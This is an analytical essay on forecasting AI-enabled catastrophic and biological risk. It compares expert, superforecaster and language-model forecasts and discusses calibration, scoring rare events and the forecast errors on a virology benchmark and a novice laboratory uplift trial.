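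A survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland used a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A single bad hurricane can do that much damage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if people try to reduce the risk, and more than 20% if they don't. They also gave 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both 12% figures cover several dangers, including help with biological weapons, so neither is a forecast of an epidemic. They also can't simply be added, because one attack could count towards both.

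In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which publishes forecasts by language models. At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and reported the median of their forecasts. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

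The first median probabilities that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO also has the models forecast the total harm from AI-related epidemics caused by humans, at several levels. One level is 100,000 deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, which the institute sets at $220 billion. The launch announcement doesn't include the biological forecasts, which are on the dashboard.

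The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. A benchmark can only score questions with known answers, so it provides little evidence of how well models predict events that have never happened. The models can also find the institute's expert surveys online, so any agreement with the experts would only weakly confirm the forecasts.

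### Why the figures can't be ranked

The 272 researchers' headline figure of 12% is six times the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2%, but the two figures are defined differently, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more worried the researchers were. The table gives the main figures with their definitions and the constant yearly risk that each would imply.

| Source | Event | Cause | Period | Forecast | Yearly |
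|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | "Numerous fatalities" | Biological terrorism | Five years from 2005 | 10% | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% of humanity dies | Engineered pathogen | To 2100 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 2022 tournament, biorisk experts | At least 10% of humanity dies | Engineered pathogen | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | At least 10% of humanity dies | AI, by any route | To 2050 | 2% | 0.08% |
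| 272 researchers | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | Dangerous AI capabilities | To 2030 | 12% | About 3% |
| AIRO | At least 10% of humanity dies | AI, by any route | To 2050 | 6% | 0.25% |

Adjusting for the period widens the gap between the researchers and the panel to roughly 35-fold. But the researchers' estimate covers events that kill at least 1 million people, or that do enough damage even if no one dies, while the panel's covers only events that kill at least about 800 million. Severity alone can change a forecast substantially. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens over the same period was 4% for killing 1% of humanity and 0.01% for extinction, a 400-fold difference.

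The yearly figures are also rough, because few forecasters expect the risk to stay constant. AIRO's forecast for the first twelve months was 0.01%, a twenty-fifth of its yearly average to 2050.

Survey estimates are harder to compare when they cover different causes than when they cover different periods, because no formula converts the risk from AI into the risk from engineered pathogens. The two risks overlap when AI helps someone engineer a virus, but a war caused by AI counts only as an AI risk, and a laboratory accident involving an engineered pathogen but no AI counts only as a pathogen risk.

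A few questions nearly match, and groups whose forecasts seem very different can be fairly close once the severity and period are the same. In 2022, superforecasters' median forecasts for states and other attackers added up to 0.19 biological weapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050. That is about 0.7% a year, roughly twice the 0.3% that the median expert gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey for a human-caused epidemic of that size.

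### Why rare-event forecasts can hardly be scored

Superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and experts gave a 3% chance. If this doesn't happen, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters by only 1.02 to 1, even after 78 years. A catastrophe would favour the experts by almost 4 to 1, though nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity went extinct.

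Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting contests are a poor fit for such risks because feedback is slow. As one substitute, the Forecasting Research Institute tried rewarding people for predicting what other participants would say. It reported that those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Skill at predicting other forecasters may be a sign of good judgement in general, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy about biological risks.

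Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on how people are asked to express them. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, the answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers. But even an effect one hundredth as large would far exceed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

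## What the cases show about expert calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. The table sorts the main forecasts by whether they predict a test score, an effect on novices, a judgement by developers, or harm.

| Kind | Who forecast what | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Scorable? |
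|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 2022 tournament: four AI results in mathematics, exams and reading | Average probability of the actual results: superforecasters 9.7%, experts 24.6% | Known by July 2025 | Expected too little progress | Yes |
| Test | 2025 survey, 68 people: a model matches the best virology team | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too late | Yes |
| Test | 2025 survey: strong long-form answers on biological threats | Mostly 2030 to 2040 | "Likely" met by July 2025 | Probably too late | Only with an agreed standard |
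| Effect | 77 people: novices with only the internet complete the core tasks | 12% | 6.6% | Too high, but within the margin of error | Yes |
| Effect | 77 people: novices with models complete the core tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high | Yes |
| Effect | 2025 survey: AI enables many non-experts to make influenza | Mostly 2030 to 2040 | No adequate trial | Unknown | Not yet |
| Judgement | A forum author in 2025: models help novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | Anthropic thought so in 2026 | Small, if Anthropic is right | Only by a developer's judgement |
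| Harm | Lugar's 85 experts: a major biological terrorist attack | 10% in five years, 20% in ten | None | Too high, if anything | Barely |
| Harm | 2025 survey: an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% given the virology milestone | Open | Unknown | Barely, from 2029 |
| Harm | Righetti and eleven reviewers: an epidemic started by a lone attacker | About 0.1% a year, or 0.6% with strong help from AI | Open | Unknown | Hardly |
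| Harm | 2022 tournament: an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2100 | Superforecasters 4%, biorisk experts 10.25% | Open | Unknown | Not before 2100, unless it happens |

Where outcomes exist, AI reached test milestones sooner than forecasters expected, and helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected.

The median forecasts implied that models would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, to 2.25 times the rate without them. Given the trial's results, the forecasters were very likely wrong about the percentage-point increase, but they could still have been right about the multiple.

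The forecasts also come from different people at different times. The institute surveyed the trial's forecasters in August 2025 or later, just after it announced that experts were underestimating AI. Some of them may have read the announcement and raised their estimates of how much models would help. If so, the forecasts for the trial were high partly because forecasters were reacting to earlier predictions that AI would reach the virology test milestone later than it did.

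### How to score a date

A forecaster who names a median date usually has a whole range of dates in mind. Let F(t) be the probability she gives to a milestone arriving by time t. If it arrives at time t*, then F(t*) is the probability she had given to its arriving that early or earlier. For a calibrated forecaster,

$$P\big(F(t^*) \le u\big) = u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

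F(t*) is below 0.05 exactly when the milestone arrives before the date by which the forecaster gave it a 5% chance, and if she is calibrated, that happens 5% of the time. Over many independent questions, her values of F(t*) should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. Too many values near 0 mean her dates are too late, too many near 1 mean they are too early, and too many at both ends mean her ranges are too narrow.

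One question is not enough to show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Consider a forecaster who gave the virology milestone a 5% chance of arriving by mid-2025 and a 50% chance by the start of 2031. A model reached it in April 2025, so F(t*), the probability he gave to its arriving by then, is just under 0.05. A calibrated forecaster gets a value that low on about one question in 20. If he had answered 100 such questions, about five values that low would be normal, but 30 would show that he consistently expects AI to progress more slowly than it does.

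One bad result is still some evidence of poor calibration. Suppose forecasters who consistently predict milestones too late get a value below 0.05 on 30% of questions, while calibrated forecasters do so on 5%. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a forecaster was consistently late, and otherwise assumed he was calibrated, should raise that to 60% after one such result.

A real respondent's median date doesn't determine F(t*), the probability they gave to the milestone happening by the date it actually did. Two virologists could both have a median of 2031, while one gave a 1% chance of it happening by early 2025 and the other gave 20%. The first forecast was much worse, but the two look identical on a chart of median dates. To measure calibration, researchers have to ask each person for several points on their curve, such as the dates by which they see a 5%, 50% and 95% chance.

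Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives every AI milestone the same very wide range of dates could be perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone planning safeguards. The s-scores that Parry and colleagues used to rank the trial's forecasters therefore reward informative predictions as well as accurate ones.

### Why 68 forecasters are not 68 observations

Everyone who expected the virology milestone after 2030 was wrong about the same event, so their errors together are hardly more evidence of poor calibration than one person's error would be. Similarly, if 68 people bet that a die won't land on six and it does, all 68 lose, but they have seen only one roll and have hardly more evidence that the die is loaded than one person would.

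Forecasters rarely agree completely, so they are worth slightly more than one observation. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average error of n forecasters is as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With 68 forecasters and a correlation of 0.9, this is 1.1. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 2. The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably high, because respondents had similar information about AI and because a milestone that comes early comes early for all of them.

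Asking 68 people was still worthwhile because it gives a much better estimate of what informed people believed in early 2025 than asking five would. Asking another 68 would make that estimate more precise, but it would add almost no evidence about whether such people are calibrated, because testing that requires forecasts of more milestones.

The rest of the record also contains few independent results. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament all reflect general progress in AI, so a forecaster who was too slow on one was likely to be too slow on the others. The 12 questions that Parry and colleagues used to rank people all concern one trial with 153 participants. The table therefore contains perhaps three independent results: fast progress on written tests, a poor success rate in one laboratory, and no major biological attack.

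### Why the virology forecast was late

Respondents may not have known what recent models could do. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had matched the median virologist on the test. Anyone could use that model through ChatGPT while the survey was running, so a virologist could have learned a lot about its abilities by asking it about her last few failed experiments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concern from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI, security and risk, who thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the subject and AI, and that such people are rare.

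But unfamiliarity explains the superforecasters' late dates less well, since they are used to researching unfamiliar subjects. It also can't explain the errors of 2022. Two of the tests in that tournament, MATH and MMLU, were public, and forecasters could look up the latest scores, but they still assigned low probabilities to the results that followed. This makes it more likely that forecasters in 2025 also misjudged the speed of AI progress, and did not just start from outdated information about the models.

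Nobody knew how well a team of virologists would do on the virology test, which excuses a wrong median but not much confidence in it. Suppose a respondent thought the best team was equally likely to score 35% or 65%, and gave models a 40% chance of reaching the lower score by mid-2025 and a 2% chance of reaching the higher one. Her overall probability that models would match the team by mid-2025 should then have been 21%, even though her median could easily have been years away. Uncertainty about the human score is therefore a reason to give early dates more weight. A respondent who gave mid-2025 only 5% must have been fairly sure either that the team would do very well or that models were weak.

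The timing of the survey explains very little of the forecast error. The survey closed about two months before o3 met the milestone, and respondents would no doubt have answered differently in May. But even if OpenAI had released o3 a year later, and no other model had met the milestone first, the median forecast would still have been at least four years and eight months too late. Surveys about AI also nearly always come shortly before a strong release. Developers released four leading models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial.

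The virology milestone was one of thirteen capabilities in the survey, and people mostly discuss it because a model reached it. The Forecasting Research Institute says it measured how teams of virologists did on the test because of what the experts had said about risk, which suggests that it didn't pick the milestone for being easy. But its partner SecureBio had built the test and was already running models on it, so the choice wasn't blind to model performance.

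A fairer check covers all thirteen milestones. One had been reached by mid-2025, and probably a second. If a forecaster gave each a 5% chance of being reached by then, and the milestones were independent, two or more would be reached about one time in seven, which is much less surprising than a one-in-20 event. But some of the other eleven may also have been reached without anyone running the study that would show it.

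These explanations make the forecast look less bad than a gap of more than five years suggests, but still not good. The results from 2022 support the same conclusion, and they can't be explained by picking out one milestone from thirteen.

### Why the trial forecasts were too high

A forecast for the novices with models combines two judgements: how many would succeed without models, and how much models would multiply that number. The table divides the median forecasts by the results to show how many times too high each judgement was. The first two numbers in each row multiply to give the third, apart from rounding.

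| | Success without models | Multiple from models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Superforecasters | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Virologists | 4.5 | 1.7 | 7.7 |

The virologists mainly overestimated novices, while the superforecasters mainly overestimated the models' effect. These are ratios of medians, so they describe the groups only roughly. The middle column is also uncertain because it compares only four successes with five. Using all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32. By that estimate, the overall forecast of the models' effect was 1.7 times too high, about the same as the error on novices. The virologists' forecast of the models' effect was almost exactly right.

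Experts can easily overrate novices. Active Site had run pilots and knew its own tasks better than anyone, yet it planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. Virologists may have been thinking of biology students, who have at least some relevant knowledge. But when Hong and colleagues looked at who managed to grow cells with only the internet, they found that scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success and biology experience did not. This suggests that a little biology experience is a poor substitute for training. It doesn't mean that training is useless, because the trial had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience.

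The other explanation is that forecasters treated the models' test scores as measures of laboratory skill. Jackson and colleagues warn against this, because a benchmark is most useful for showing that a capability exists and provides little evidence of how likely people are to use it or what would happen if they did. Active Site also relied on biology benchmark scores when choosing which models to offer participants.

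There were already reasons for doubt. Hong and colleagues point out that randomised trials in education, software development and political persuasion have often produced results that people would not expect from benchmark scores. Laboratory evidence also depends on who does the work. Cai reports that his team has validated AI-written protocols in real laboratories. This shows that the instructions can work, but a novice may be unable to follow them or may never ask for the right ones.

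Expecting models to give novices no help would have been just as wrong. On the computer-based tasks studied by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did far better than those without, and Scale AI adds that their advantage often grew as they spent longer on a task. The forecasters didn't have these results, but many presumably expected something similar and assumed it would carry over to laboratory work.

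It is hard to tell how much the planners and forecasters reasoned from test scores. Active Site's planners expected models to help most with joining DNA, where much of the work happens on a computer, which is consistent with reasoning from test scores. There is no similar evidence about the 77 forecasters. Before the next trial, the institute could find out by telling a random half of its respondents how models do on the latest biology tests and seeing whether they forecast more uplift than the rest.

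Overrating people may have contributed to both the late date for the virology test and the high forecasts for the trial. Respondents who didn't expect virologists to score as low as they did would have overestimated the score a model needed to match them. The trial's forecasters overestimated what novices could do on their own, which may have raised their forecasts for novices with AI as well. This can't be the full explanation, because the superforecasters were nearly right about unaided novices but still expected models to double the novices' success rate.

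### Were superforecasters more accurate?

Neither domain experts nor superforecasters were consistently more accurate. On the AI questions from 2022, domain experts assigned the actual results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Both groups predicted that the virology milestone would come years later than it did. In the trial, superforecasters' predictions were closest to the result, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

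Superforecasters tend to expect less change than experts do. This made their forecasts less accurate when AI improved quickly and more accurate when a laboratory trial found little effect. Accuracy on questions about AI progress may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on questions about trial results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were unsure whether superforecasters could usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help an attacker with a particular step. The laboratory trial is the closest thing to a test of this so far, and it gives slight evidence that they can, but it is only one trial.

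The tournament results suggest that combining people's forecasts matters more than which group they come from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would move a typical forecaster to around the 84th percentile. Someone who can afford 20 forecasters should probably hire some from each group and use the median.

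Taking the median removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, which is why the medians for the virology test and the trial were so far off. Even in the tournament, the medians did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. For questions about test scores, it therefore makes sense for forecasters to start from the trend and depart from it only if they have a specific reason. Forecasters have no comparable trend for novices in laboratories, because only one large trial exists.

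### Does accuracy on milestones carry over to epidemics?

Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), argues that superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophic risk are more likely to be right than domain experts' estimates. He notes that people with lower estimates were better at predicting what other participants would say, and that people with high estimates showed signs of bias towards pessimism. He also cites what he calls "scant evidence" from the two groups' track records.

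Part of that record is a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, who later reviewed Righetti's risk model. It describes a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Clancy adds up the high ends of their ranges and gets 5.4 expected attacks. This total exaggerates what the experts expected, because they thought the high ends of their ranges were unlikely. The project also had no superforecasters, so it could at most show that experts' forecasts were too high, not that superforecasters would have done better.

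The tournament provides more direct evidence, but it doesn't support trusting one side's view of long-term risk over the other's. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. One reason may be that 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen, are a poor measure of skill, which would make any real relationship between skill and risk estimates look weaker than it is. Good forecasters may still see the risk differently, but nobody can yet use short-run scores to decide whose estimate to believe.

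The laboratory trial hardly changes this. After seeing its result, six of the 15 people who had predicted it best lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, eight left it unchanged and one raised it. The proportions were similar among all 65 people who answered again. Predicting the trial well also doesn't show that a person has any particular insight into whether someone would want to cause an outbreak, avoid getting caught or release something that spreads.

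In most fields, people check a risk model against what later happened. Jackson and colleagues give the example of flood models, which insurers can compare with flood records. No such record exists for AI-enabled epidemics, and the risk estimates are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model when the whole can't be checked. In Righetti's model, for instance, a laboratory trial can check the estimated share of novices who could make a virus. A forecaster with an excellent record on such trials would have earned some trust on that number, which is one of five that Righetti multiplies together. That record would not show whether the forecaster can predict how many people would attempt an attack, where the evidence is weakest.

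They also point out that two models can produce very different estimates of harm but the same answer about which precaution would help most. Comparing precautions may be a more realistic use for forecasts in biology. If people who put the risk at 0.01% and people who put it at 1% both expect DNA screening to reduce it more than any other measure, a government can act on that without knowing whose estimate is right.

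More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. One of these questions is about the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, and both superforecasters and experts expected about two. Such emergencies can start naturally, so even a perfect forecast would be better evidence of skill at predicting natural outbreaks than attacks.
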